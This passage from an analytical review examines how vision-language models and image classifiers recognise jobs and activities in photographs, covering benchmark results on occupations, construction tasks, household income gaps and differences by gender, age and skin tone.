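The same clues can mislead the classifier. It labelled a lifeguard "carpenter" because of wooden structures in the picture. It labelled a soldier at a machine gun "musician", apparently because someone bent over a machine gun outdoors resembles an outdoor musician. It labelled a traffic officer on a bus "flight attendant" because the inside of a bus looks like an aircraft cabin, and it labelled nurses "gardener" because of potted plants. Nurses and traffic officers usually wear uniforms, so clear clues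 from clothing did not always outweigh misleading ones in the background.

Dammu and colleagues found these cases by a systematic search. For each misclassified picture, they looked at the pictures with the most similar internal features, and counted the mistake as a weak spot if at least 70% of those neighbours belonged to the wrongly chosen job. They found at most 139 weak spots, depending on how far they extended the search. An accuracy of 80% on 6,278 pictures implies about 1,250 errors, so 139 is roughly a tenth of them. The potted plants and the bus may therefore not be typical of the classifier's errors.

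Uniforms also change. Gustafson and colleagues note that many of FACET's doctors and nurses wear far more protective equipment than they would have before the COVID-19 pandemic. A model trained on older photographs would have had few examples of medical staff dressed like that.

Clothing helps only if it differs between jobs. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, a collection of synthetic images of people in various occupations, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2024) found that accountants, brokers, attorneys, economists and engineers in formal dress looked alike. Most of these are well-paid and respected professions, which counts against the idea that high status makes a job easy to recognise. Doctors and pilots, the two high-status jobs that VIGNETTE's models recognised well, are unusual among the professions in having a uniform.

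Many photographs of people give no hint of a job. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), a study of 22 open vision-language models, provides a rough measure of how many. To find pictures without occupational clues, the researchers asked another model, InternVL2-40B, whether it could recognise a particular job in each of 204,671 photographs. They discarded every picture for which the probability of "yes" was above 25%. This removed about half of PATA, the collection of real photographs that Raj and colleagues also used, but very few of the tightly cropped faces in the FairFace collection. On a sample of 5,971 pictures, InternVL2-40B agreed with GPT-4V about 90% of the time. The researchers did not compare either model with people, so the figures show only how often a model finds a job in a picture.

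### Scores on real photographs

The highest scores come from IdenProf, a collection Moses Olafenwa published in 2018 with 1,100 photographs for each of ten jobs: chef, doctor, engineer, farmer, firefighter, judge, mechanic, pilot, police officer and waiter. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* tested 22 models by having them choose from a list of all ten jobs. It reports accuracy of around 95% for most models, but the averages for the seven model families range from 86% to 93%, so the typical model probably scored a little above 90%. The two weakest models scored 77% and 79%.

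Models from 2024 could recognise most of the jobs in IdenProf, which include doctor, pilot, farmer and chef. The published scores don't separate the jobs, so the models could have recognised one of them badly despite a good average.

FACET allows some comparison between jobs. Gustafson and colleagues gave CLIP all 52 class names and tested it, along with a classifier trained on the full ImageNet, on the about 21,000 photographs with only one annotated person. They published recall for seven classes, chosen because at least one of the two models had an especially large gap between age groups. These are the figures for people who looked between 25 and 65.

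| Class | CLIP | Classifier trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Guitarist | 80.2% | 47.9% |
| Baseball player | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Seller | 72.8% | 53.4% |
| Labourer | 52.7% | 52.9% |
| Painter | 51.0% | 43.1% |
| Guard | 32.9% | 31.7% |
| Speaker | 28.5% | 25.7% |

Random guessing would give about 2%. Both models did badly on guards and speakers, which suggests that the classes themselves are the problem. FACET also lists soldiers and "lawmen", who can look much like guards, and someone talking into a microphone might be a speaker, a singer or a reporter. But CLIP recognised 80% of guitarists, while the other model recognised less than half of them in the same pictures, so a low score from a single model is poor evidence that a job is hard to recognise.

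Farmers and doctors are not among these seven classes, but the appendix has results for both from two other models. For each model, a box counted as correct if it had the right label and overlapped the person's true position by at least half. Detic, a detector that draws boxes around things and labels them, found 97% of farmers and 89% of doctors in the same middle age group. OFA, a vision-language model that was given the name of the class and had to draw a box around the person it described, found 10% of farmers and 52% of doctors.

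Neither result measures exactly what a photo library needs. Detic could give each person several labels, and the researchers counted its best 100 guesses per picture, so a farmer counted as found even if the model ranked "gardener" higher. OFA was told which class to look for and did poorly on most classes. It may have boxed the field or the tractor when asked for a farmer, though nobody checked. Still, the job that was easier for one model was harder for the other, in photographs that human annotators had confirmed.

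Detic's other results don't follow status either. It found 93% of waiters and 86% of labourers, but only 35% of judges and 26% of reporters. None of the tests in this section compares its scores with a scale of prestige or pay. That comparison would be easy with FACET, which covers about thirty jobs and lists recall for each in its appendix.

Only the classifier that Dammu and colleagues trained was tested on real photographs of both doctors and coal miners. It recognised 83% of the coal miners, 79% of the doctors, 79% of the firefighters and 66% of the nurses. A test class could have as few as 100 pictures, so the difference between miners and doctors could easily be chance, but there is no sign that miners were harder to recognise. ImageNet's miners had also passed the imageability test and presumably appear in helmets, in or near a mine, whereas VIGNETTE's miners were doing yoga and playing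 chess. The results most likely differ because pictures of miners away from a mine lack most of the cues that identify the job.

The best models did much worse on news photographs. *HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 vision-language models on about 1,500 lead images from news articles published between April and September 2024. For one task, a multiple-choice test with four options, it reports accuracy separately for age, gender, race, occupation and sport. On occupation, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68.5% and GPT-4o 66.8%. The weakest model, Llama-3.2, scored 44.9%, against 25% for guessing. That low score makes Llama-3.2's errors in VIGNETTE's factuality test, where it was one of three models, less surprising.

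### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Choices | Pictures | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdenProf | 10 jobs | Photographs sorted by job | 22 vision-language models | 86–93% (averages by family) |
| 40 ImageNet jobs | 40 jobs | Search results for each job | ResNet50, retrained on these jobs | 80% |
| HumaniBench, occupation | 4 answers | News photographs | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 69% and 67% |
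| 143 ImageNet categories | 143 categories | Search results for each category | Network trained from scratch | 56% |
| FACET | 52 classes | Captioned photographs, checked by annotators | CLIP | 29–80% in seven classes |

The similarity of the answer choices probably affects scores more than their number. HumaniBench offers the fewest choices, yet its scores are well below those on IdenProf. IdenProf has doctors but no nurses, police officers but no guards or soldiers, and pilots but no flight attendants. Its engineers are the only office professionals on the list, so a model could get them right by elimination. FACET includes several of the similar occupations that IdenProf omits, and it also has farmers, gardeners and labourers. People wrote the wrong answers in HumaniBench and probably chose plausible ones. Plausible wrong answers also lowered GPT-4o's score on ImageNet in tests by Kisel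 and colleagues.

The pictures also differ, because ImageNet's photographs were chosen to illustrate a job, whereas a news photograph illustrates a story and may not show whether the person in it is a minister, a witness or a company director. Occupation was still the easiest of HumaniBench's five categories for both leading models. On race, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 60.0% and GPT-4o 58.3%. The low occupation scores therefore reflect the difficulty of the whole test rather than a particular weakness with jobs.

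Scoring rules add to the gap. Raza and colleagues mark a model wrong if it answers "Uncertain" or declines to answer, even though caution can be the right response to a photograph of a stranger in a suit. FACET is more lenient and accepts either label when annotators gave a person two. HumaniBench may also favour GPT-4o slightly, because GPT-4o drafted the questions before ten experts revised them.

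Training explains some of the rest. CLIP was not trained specifically on FACET's classes, while the ImageNet classifiers learned from thousands of pictures from the same source as the test. One of those classifiers scored 80% and the other 56%, though both used ImageNet's pictures of people. The better one started from a network already trained on images, and it chose from 40 broad jobs instead of 143 narrower categories.

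The newest models in these tests date from early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. But better perception would not help them tell an accountant from an economist in the same suit, because nothing in the photograph distinguishes the two.

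## Manual work, poor homes and rural settings

VIGNETTE's low scores for farming and plumbing came from generated pictures, some of which may not have shown the activity. Photographs of people doing manual work are a fairer test. Researchers have tested models on photographs from building sites, but there is much less evidence for farms, workshops and market stalls. The longest-running research uses photographs of household objects, which models recognise less well the poorer the home is.

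### Ten tasks on a building site

Bui, Chodosh and Tavakoli (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand Construction Workers?*, tested GPT-4o, Microsoft's Florence 2 and LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 photographs of construction sites from free image libraries and existing datasets. They labelled every photograph for ten actions and asked each model a separate yes-or-no question about each action in each photograph, so guessing would score 50%. None of the models had extra training on construction.

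| Action | GPT-4o | Florence 2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety protocols | 91.5% | 25.9% | 50.5% |
| Mixing cement or concrete | 88.4% | 83.0% | 47.6% |
| Taking breaks | 88.0% | 83.4% | 51.4% |
| Collaborating in teams | 83.3% | 64.1% | 49.0% |
| Communicating with supervisors | 82.9% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Lifting and carrying materials | 78.6% | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Operating heavy machinery | 76.2% | 53.3% | 51.0% |
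| Inspecting completed work | 75.3% | 22.3% | 49.1% |
| Measuring and marking surfaces | 71.8% | 63.2% | 45.9% |
| Using hand tools | 62.8% | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| Average | 79.9% | 56.8% | 50.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 scored close to chance on every action. GPT-4o scored 80%, but yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, 80% on such questions is equivalent to about 70% on questions with four options, which is close to the 67% that GPT-4o scored on occupations in HumaniBench's news photographs.

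The scores for single actions are harder to interpret because they depend on how many photographs show the action. If only 100 of the 1,000 showed someone mixing concrete, a model that always answered "no" would score 90%. GPT-4o can't have done this for every action, since its recall averaged 76%, but Bui and colleagues publish recall only as an average over the ten actions. GPT-4o and Florence 2 both did well on mixing concrete and taking breaks, as one would expect if few photographs showed either. GPT-4o also scored 96.7% on "frustrated", one of the emotions tested. It is unlikely to recognise frustration that reliably from a photograph of a building site, so probably very few photographs showed frustrated workers.

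Florence 2's scores of 22% and 26% are so far below chance that it probably gave nearly the same answer for every photograph, and usually the wrong one. The action GPT-4o scored lowest on was using hand tools, at 63%, which suggests it may also do poorly on plumbing and carpentry, since people do both largely with hand tools.

The researchers discuss one photograph in detail to illustrate the errors. Florence 2 and LLaVA-1.5 both reported heavy machinery, carrying and surface marking, none of which was there. GPT-4o avoided these mistakes, but both it and LLaVA-1.5 missed that someone was mixing concrete. A single photograph can't show whether such errors are typical. GPT-4o's 88% on mixing concrete can't either, since few photographs may have shown it.

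### Why manual tasks look alike in a still picture

Clothing may explain why models recognise doctors and pilots, but it is little help here. A helmet and a bright vest identify a construction worker, yet everyone on the site may be wearing them, whatever their task. A model could therefore be good at naming the job but poor at naming the activity.

Many manual tasks differ mainly in movement or purpose. Someone holding a plank may be lifting it, putting it down or measuring it, and someone looking at a wall may be inspecting it or resting. Hands often hide small tools, and a drill looks the same whether the person holding it is fixing a pipe or a shelf.

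Bui and colleagues found that all three models struggled to separate teamwork from talking to a supervisor, which is understandable because a photograph of two people talking seldom shows who is in charge. Even so, GPT-4o scored about 83% on both, above its average. It also tended to confuse operating heavy machinery with following safety protocols, though a driver in a helmet is doing both. The example photograph also had several correct labels, so the ten actions can overlap, unlike "farmer" and "pilot". The paper reports no check on whether a second person would label the photographs the same way.

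The researchers see the reliance on still images as the basic limitation and recommend video or other signals, such as sound. An earlier system they describe classified tasks such as bricklaying and plastering with over 78% accuracy by tracking workers' posture in video. That is no higher than GPT-4o's average from still photographs. The tests are too different to compare directly, but video evidently does not make these tasks easy to identify.

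### Farms without farmers

No comparable breakdown by task seems to exist for farming, craft, street vending or paid domestic work. Researchers have tested models on many farm images, but most of these show plants. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025), which covers crops, weeds and pests, no model with freely downloadable weights got more than 55% of the multiple-choice questions right.

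Part of the difficulty is that models lack knowledge. For *AgroBench*, Shinoda, Inoue and colleagues (2025) had agronomists annotate questions on 203 crops and 682 diseases. Of the model errors they classified, they attributed 51.92% to missing knowledge and 32.69% to misperceiving the image, including one case of a misidentified farm machine. Those percentages match 27 and 17 out of 52, so the sample of errors may have been small.

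*Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report* (2026) supports the same explanation. A simple classifier trained on features from the models' vision components could separate the agricultural classes, so the models had encoded differences that they failed to name. Zhang and colleagues had found the same with LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet.

This work is only indirectly relevant to whether a model recognises a farmer. A model that can't tell a crop from a weed has one less clue to whether the person beside it is farming or gardening. Crafts and trades have even less coverage. *IndicVisionBench* (2025), a benchmark of Indian culture, does include "key industries and occupations" among its thirteen image topics, but it groups factories and trades under that one heading.

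### Household objects and income

Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world, records each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used 20,455 of its pictures, covering 117 classes such as soap, stoves and toothbrushes, to test the tagging services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Clarifai and one publicly available type of network. Human judges counted a system's answer as correct if any of its first five labels matched the object.

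All six systems were more accurate on pictures from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Since poor homes are concentrated in certain countries, the researchers repeated the analysis on 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so differences between countries could not fully explain the gap.

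Two studies found the same pattern in CLIP. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) found that its accuracy fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes, again counting a correct answer anywhere in its first five. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) measured how well CLIP judged each picture to fit its label, and found a moderate correlation of 0.35 between this score and income. The average score rose most between the poorest quarter of the pictures (0.233) and the next (0.250), and was almost identical in the top two (0.257 and 0.256).

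The same study includes a few household tasks and work tools, which are the closest this research comes to covering manual work. For each topic, the researchers ranked every photograph by how well it fit the label, then kept the same number of top-ranked photographs as there were true pictures of the topic. Recall is the share of each income group's true pictures that were kept.

| Topic | Recall, poorest quarter | Recall, richest quarter |
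|---|---|---|
| Washing hands | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| Doing dishes | 0.0% | 44.2% |
| Tools | 5.8% | 52.4% |
| Getting water | 2.0% | 13.7% |
| Wheelbarrow | 22.2% | 57.1% |

These gaps are very large, but the method exaggerates them. It ranks pictures from poor and rich homes together for a limited number of places, so a photograph of someone washing up in a basin can be left out because a photograph of a kitchen sink fits the label better. CLIP might still choose "doing dishes" for the basin photograph if it had to pick from a list of labels. But a photo search would rank pictures in the same way, so its first results for "doing dishes" would come almost entirely from richer homes.

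### Why the poorest homes did worst

DeVries and colleagues gave two reasons for these errors. Objects look different from place to place, and all five cloud services mistook a piece of soap from Nepal for food. Objects also appear in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. The researchers attributed both problems to training images, which came disproportionately from Europe and North America and which collectors had usually found by searching in English. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns visibly different pictures from searching in English.

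Gustafson, Richards and colleagues looked for causes by having annotators compare about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with typical examples of the same class and record the differences. Annotators marked texture as a difference in 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes but only 2.0% from high-income homes. In low-income homes, CLIP's errors were most strongly associated with unusual texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting. Image resolution explained almost nothing, and the number of training pictures per class explained little.

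Nwatu and colleagues emphasise that poorer households improvise more and own fewer standardised goods, so a single label covers things that look very different. The collection's "toilet paper" images include grass, leaves, newspaper and water, and CLIP's recall for that label rises from 7.3% in the poorest quarter to 86.5% in the richest.

The original label often names an object's purpose, and in poor homes a different object may serve that purpose. If a photograph of grass is labelled "toilet paper", CLIP can hardly be blamed for not recognising it. In the study by Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, annotators disputed 18.1% of the labels. When other people reviewed the disputed pictures, 88% of their judgements on the label "toilet paper" rejected it, as did 84% of those on "refrigerators".

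Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, measured this problem by using language models to name the object in each picture. On average, 38.25% of the names did not match the original label. For example, the collection labels a picture of charcoal from a home in Malawi "toothpaste" because the family cleans their teeth with it. When the researchers replaced labels with descriptions of function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for a bed, the gap between rich and poor homes in CLIP's results shrank by a median of 6 points, so some of the measured gap came from the original labels.

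### What household objects reveal about jobs

The Dollar Street studies show that image recognition is less accurate when things look different from the pictures a model learned from. This probably applies to occupations too, because Dammu and colleagues found with heatmaps that models use tools and surroundings to identify a job. A farmer weeding with a home-made hoe beside a mud-brick house offers fewer familiar clues than one on a tractor. Dark interiors and half-hidden tools should also make a cobbler or a mechanic harder to recognise.

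However, the studies do not measure how well a model recognises farmers or other workers. They also lend less support to the idea that models recognise people better the higher their status, because household income and occupational status are different things. A janitor in an American office has a low-status job but works among objects that training images cover well, while a respected village doctor may work in a dim room with few of the usual instruments. The doctor should be harder to recognise than the janitor if setting causes the errors, and easier if status does. Testing this would require photographs of the same jobs in rich and poor places, which Dollar Street does not provide.

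### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Several generations of models have recognised objects from rich homes more accurately than objects from poor ones. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained Google's SigLIP, a model of the same type as CLIP, on ten billion images with English captions. It recognised 29.9% of objects from homes with monthly incomes under $200 and 62.4% from homes with $1,998 or more. Training on images from the whole web, with the captions translated into English, narrowed the difference from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points.

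*DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large image model from Meta, reports a 23% drop from the highest-income group to the lowest. The gap between Europe and Africa was a little over 14%, compared with more than 17% for the previous version. These figures can't be compared with those from the earlier studies to show whether results have improved, because the studies used different classes and some counted an image as correctly identified if any of five answers was right.

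*STAMP* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It proposes a way to predict which models will perform best on unfamiliar images. The models it favours were more accurate at every income level, but the gains were larger for richer homes. The test covered incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, so it left out the poorest homes, where CLIP had done worst.

Differences between countries also persist in video. On *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), the best model's accuracy fell to 28.0% for Telugu and 31.6% for Tamil, two languages of southern India. The researchers attribute the pattern to a Western and English-centric bias, but that explanation does not fit well with the models doing best in Korean as well as British English. Since the language changes along with the place, low scores may also reflect difficulty with the languages.

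*CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison by continent. It tested 16 models on 31,382 multiple-choice questions about cultural concepts, such as Peking opera and Florence Cathedral, from 188 countries and regions. The last column below compares error rates, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | Americas | Extra errors, Africa against Americas |
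|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 55.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% | 63.3% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2 (11 billion) | 74.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.9% | 86.1% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 90.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 25% |

The gap between Africa and the Americas is 2.2 points for GPT-4o and 7.7 for LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4o's gap is smaller because it makes fewer mistakes everywhere, but its mistakes are spread just as unevenly. It made 25% more errors on African concepts than on American ones, compared with 21% more for LLaVA-1.5.

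GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since Liu and colleagues used it to extract the concepts and write the questions. The continental scores also combine three kinds of question, only one of which simply asks a model to identify what the picture shows. GPT-4o scored 84.7% on that kind, compared with 96.2% on questions that describe a scene and ask for an interpretation. A model could answer some of the interpretation questions without looking at the picture.

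The benchmark's 15 categories include handicrafts and local markets, but the handicraft questions are about finished objects. A model could do well on them by recognising woven cloth, even if it could not recognise that a person at a loom is weaving.

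## How the worker's gender, skin tone and age change the answer

The homes in Dollar Street differ in lighting, objects and furniture, so errors on those photographs reveal little about how a system treats people. To test whether a system recognises a job equally well whoever is doing it, researchers need pictures in which the work is equally visible and only the worker changes. Some researchers sort real photographs by the worker's apparent gender, age or skin tone. Others make artificial pictures that differ in one of these traits and are otherwise as similar as possible.

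### Recall gaps in FACET's photographs

FACET's annotators recorded each person's perceived gender, age group and skin tone as well as their job or activity, which lets researchers compare results between groups. Gustafson and colleagues call the recall gap between two groups a disparity, and calculate it by subtracting the second group's recall from the first's.

CLIP chose "seller" for 57.5% of the sellers who looked under 25 and for 86.2% of those who looked over 65. The disparity is 57.5 − 86.2 = −28.7 points, which is negative because CLIP did better on the older group. A model that recognized no sellers in either group would have a disparity of zero.

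The researchers publish the gender gaps in recall, but not the recall for each group. They compared two groups only if each had at least 50 examples among FACET's one-person photographs. These are CLIP's ten largest gaps in each direction, in percentage points.

| Class | Recognised better | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dancer | Women | 21.7 |
| Retailer | Women | 17.0 |
| Gardener | Men | 16.4 |
| Reporter | Women | 16.0 |
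| Craftsman | Men | 13.6 |
| Nurse | Women | 12.9 |
| Student | Women | 12.8 |
| Labourer | Men | 10.3 |
| Skateboarder | Men | 8.8 |
| Person praying | Men | 8.8 |
| Gymnast | Women | 8.5 |
| Waiter | Men | 8.3 |
| Painter | Women | 6.1 |
| Speaker | Men | 5.4 |
| Hairdresser | Women | 5.2 |
| Climber | Women | 5.1 |
| Horseman | Women | 4.5 |
| Guitarist | Men | 4.0 |
| Singer | Men | 1.6 |
| Lawman | Men | 1.4 |

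Some of these gaps, such as those for nurses, dancers and labourers, follow familiar stereotypes. Others match no obvious stereotype, since few people would think of praying as a male activity or of reporters, students and climbers as typically women.

The reporter gap might come from confusion with another class. If CLIP tended to label a woman holding a microphone "reporter" and a man holding one "speaker", it would identify female reporters and male speakers more accurately, which is the pattern in the table. Counts of the wrong labels CLIP chose would show whether this happened, but the researchers did not publish them.

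The wording of the labels may matter too. Captions often call a woman who waits at tables a waitress, so the word "waiter" may fit her photograph less well than a man's. "Craftsman" could have the same effect. But CLIP was more accurate for women than for men on "horseman", and the gap for "lawman" was only 1.4 points, so a masculine word does not always favour men.

Farmers and doctors are not in the table. FACET has hundreds of men and women in both classes, so they almost certainly met the minimum of 50. If so, their absence means CLIP's gap for them was at most 1.4 points in men's favour or 4.5 in women's. The gap was much smaller for farmers than for gardeners, even though the two jobs look alike.

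Some of the smaller gaps are doubtful because the samples are small. FACET contains only 85 women hairdressers and 87 women guitarists, and even fewer who appear alone in a photograph. A gap of 4 or 5 points in those classes represents about four women or fewer. The gap for gardeners is harder to attribute to chance, though it is based on at most 173 women.

A model can also have higher recall for one group because it applies a label to that group too often. Gustafson and colleagues checked this by comparing how often CLIP correctly withheld each label from women and from men. The largest difference was for "retailer", which CLIP wrongly applied to women 3.8 percentage points more often than to men. If about a fifth of the 21,000 photographs show women, as in FACET as a whole, that is roughly 170 extra women mislabelled as retailers. FACET has only 234 women who are retailers, so much of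 their 17-point advantage in recall probably comes from CLIP overusing the label for women. The researchers give no such figure for nurses, so CLIP may overuse "nurse" for women as well.

### Age and skin tone in the same photographs

CLIP's largest age gap, 28.7 points between older and younger sellers, exceeds all its gender gaps. CLIP also did better on older labourers (61.7%, against 49.0% for younger ones) and older speakers (30.6% against 17.6%). The classifier trained on ImageNet did better on older people in all three classes. It also recognised more of the older painters (57.8%, against 37.0% of younger ones), but CLIP did slightly better on younger painters.

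The researchers also report a gap of nearly 27 points between age groups for nurses in OFA, the model that draws a box around the person a word describes, though this test involves locating nurses in a picture rather than naming their job. The gap is hard to reconcile with the paper's own appendix, where OFA's average recall was 31.8% for younger nurses, 24.8% for middle-aged ones and 34.5% for older ones, a spread of under 10 points. Only 24 nurses in FACET looked over 65, so a single nurse would shift the older group's figure by at least four points.

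For skin tone, the FACET paper concentrates on whether a system detects the person at all. Annotators matched each person to a scale of ten skin tones, and the researchers ran a standard detector that only had to draw a box around each person. It found 98.4% of people with the lightest tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest. When the box had to fit more closely, the figures were 85.0% and 80.4%. A system cannot name the job of someone it has missed, but a two-point difference is small compared with CLIP's gaps by gender and age.

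### Choosing "his" or "her"

*VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) reverses the task by giving the model the job and testing whether it can choose the pronoun that matches the worker's gender. Its 690 photographs cover 23 occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each. In 230 of them, the worker appears alone with an object, and the model chooses between captions such as "the doctor and his stethoscope" and "the doctor and her stethoscope". In the other 460, the worker appears with a second person, such as a doctor with a patient, and the model has to work out which of the two is the doctor.

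The measure, resolution accuracy, is the share of pictures for which the model picks the right pronoun. The gap for an occupation is the accuracy for men minus the accuracy for women. For example, a model that is right about four of five men doctors and two of five women doctors has a gap of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The researchers tested eight models, four of which appear below with the gap in brackets. CLIP and SLIP score captions, while BLIP-2 and GIT write them.

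| Model | Worker alone | Two people of the same gender | A man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.92 (−0.14) | 0.79 (−0.18) | 0.36 (−0.35) |
| SLIP | 0.77 (+0.14) | 0.51 (+0.12) | 0.34 (+0.17) |
| BLIP-2 | 0.92 (−0.09) | 0.93 (+0.06) | 0.60 (+0.09) |
| GIT | 0.96 (−0.07) | 0.97 (−0.07) | 0.48 (−0.47) |

CLIP did worse than chance (0.5) when the picture showed a man and a woman. Its average of 0.36 and gap of −0.35 imply that it chose the right pronoun for roughly 54% of the women workers and 18% of the men, so it chose "her" for about 82% of the men working beside a woman. The negative gap therefore mostly reflects a tendency to choose "her" whenever a woman is in the picture, rather than an ability to recognise women better. GIT's figures imply the same tendency.

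In a second task, Hall and colleagues searched the two-person pictures with neutral captions such as "the doctor and their patient". The top results slightly favoured men for nearly every model, including CLIP. CLIP therefore leaned towards "her" when choosing a pronoun but towards men when ranking pictures, so a single bias score for a model can be misleading.

BLIP-2's gender gaps in accuracy tended to follow the US workforce, with better accuracy for men in occupations where men are the majority. CLIP's gaps showed no such pattern. This comparison is rough because each occupation and type of scene had five to ten pictures of each gender, so one picture shifts a group's accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

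The researchers dropped plumbers from the test, partly because "the plumber and their houseowner" is not natural English and partly because they could not find five suitable photographs of a woman plumber with a male client. Requiring equal numbers of men and women excludes the jobs in which one gender is rarest in photographs, which are the jobs where one would expect the largest gaps.

### The same picture with a different worker

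Even when researchers use equal numbers of photographs of men and women at work, the photographs differ in other ways, such as pose and background. In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove those differences by having an image generator draw workers and an editing program alter each picture with an instruction such as "turn her into a male". The model under test then chose between the correct occupation and a similar one that the opposite gender dominates in the United States, such as chief executive and executive secretary. The test has 34,581 pairs of questions covering 177 occupations.

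The bias for two occupations, such as pilot and flight attendant, is the average increase in the probability of the male-dominated answer (here, pilot) when the worker is a man instead of a woman.

| Picture (invented figures) | Probability of "pilot" for a man | Probability of "pilot" for a woman | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at work | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Flight attendant at work | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

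The bias is the average of the two rises, or 25 points. In this example, a woman pilot is still more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly, but by a much smaller margin than a male pilot.

The average shift was 3.09 points across 15 open models and three versions of the test. Xiao and colleagues ignored the direction of each shift when averaging, so random variation alone would produce an average above zero. But the shifts correlated at 0.68 with the gender make-up of each occupation in US labour statistics, which chance would not explain.

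The largest shifts were far above the average, at 37 points for dentist against dental hygienist, 34 for chief executive against executive secretary and 31 for surgeon against surgical technologist. The shift for pilot against flight attendant was 25 points. VIGNETTE's models did well on pilots, but this result suggests that a model's success can depend on whether the pilot is a man.

Those figures come from a version of the test in which the question also mentioned the person's gender. In another version, the question referred to "the person" and only the picture changed. The average shift for individual models then ranged from 0.2 to 10.5 points, and InternLM-XComposer2 shifted by 37.8 points on its worst pair.

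Xiao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more biased, but part of this trend arises because a model that hardly uses the picture cannot react much to the worker's gender. LLaVA-1.5's smaller version was right 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and usually changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the options. Its low bias score therefore does not show that it is fair.

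Google's Gemini-Pro had nearly three times the bias of GPT-4o on the ten worst pairs. The researchers chose those pairs because the open models did badly on them, so the results don't show how either system performs across all 177 occupations.

The edited pictures probably differ in more than gender. An editing program that turns a woman into a man may also alter the hair or clothes, and clothes are a clue to the job. The researchers automatically checked that each picture had one person of the intended gender, but not whether the occupation was still recognisable after the edit. This matters less than in VIGNETTE, because flaws that both pictures share cancel out in the comparison.

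### Results for newer models

Researchers have tested more recent models mostly on whether they see or guess gender, not on whether they name the job equally well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, used FACET's photographs and swapped the gender in the question, asking, for instance, whether there was a male nurse in a photograph of a woman nurse. When the question had the wrong gender, MiniCPM-V 2.6 gave "yes" an average probability of 62%, compared with 40% for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 and 11% for the larger one. Zhao and colleagues call this a bias score, but it would also be high for a model that agreed with whatever it was asked. InternVL3.5, a 2025 model, reacted most strongly to the swap, as a model that sees the worker's gender correctly should.

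Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested four models on generated pictures of workers whose faces and other signs of gender were hidden. When told to guess the worker's gender, all four called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of pictures, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. They called nurses male in 33% to 58% of pictures. Both jobs are stereotypically female, so the models seem to have a general default of "male" that often overrides the stereotype.

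The same models identified gender accurately when it was visible, and newer ones seem able to as well. In *Melange* (2026), a test with generated scenes of two people, 23 models picked out the person with the relevant attribute 90% to 95% of the time. None of these 2026 tests had the models name a job, so there is little direct evidence on whether current models recognise a woman's occupation as reliably as a man's.

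### Changing only the skin tone

Software that simulates people can keep a scene more constant than an editing program can. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) rendered 8,400 short videos of a single person performing an action, one for each combination of seven skin tones, 20 actions, ten movements per action, two camera distances and three backgrounds. For the skin-tone comparison, they kept only the camera distance and background that worked best for each action, which left 1,400 videos of 200 movements, each shown in seven skin tones.

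Researchers tested five models that label actions in video and dropped two that performed close to chance. For the other three, they measured the share of the 200 movements whose label changed between two skin tones. All three changed some labels, and TC-CLIP, the most accurate, changed the most for every pair of skin tones. The researchers give the actual rates only in a chart.

In one of the researchers' two examples, a model recognised a light-skinned figure as cartwheeling but labelled a darker-skinned one making the same movement "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art. In the other, the label changed from "jumpstyle dancing" to "juggling soccer ball". The first change looks like a stereotype, but the second has no obvious explanation of that kind. The researchers do not break the changes down by action, so it is unclear whether labels changed more often for dances and martial arts.

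Since nothing else in the videos differed, skin tone must have caused the changes. Băltărețu and colleagues report how often labels changed, not how often they were right for each tone, so their results don't show that the models did worse on darker skin. They also did not test an unimportant change, such as a new shirt colour, which might change just as many labels when a model is already unsure.

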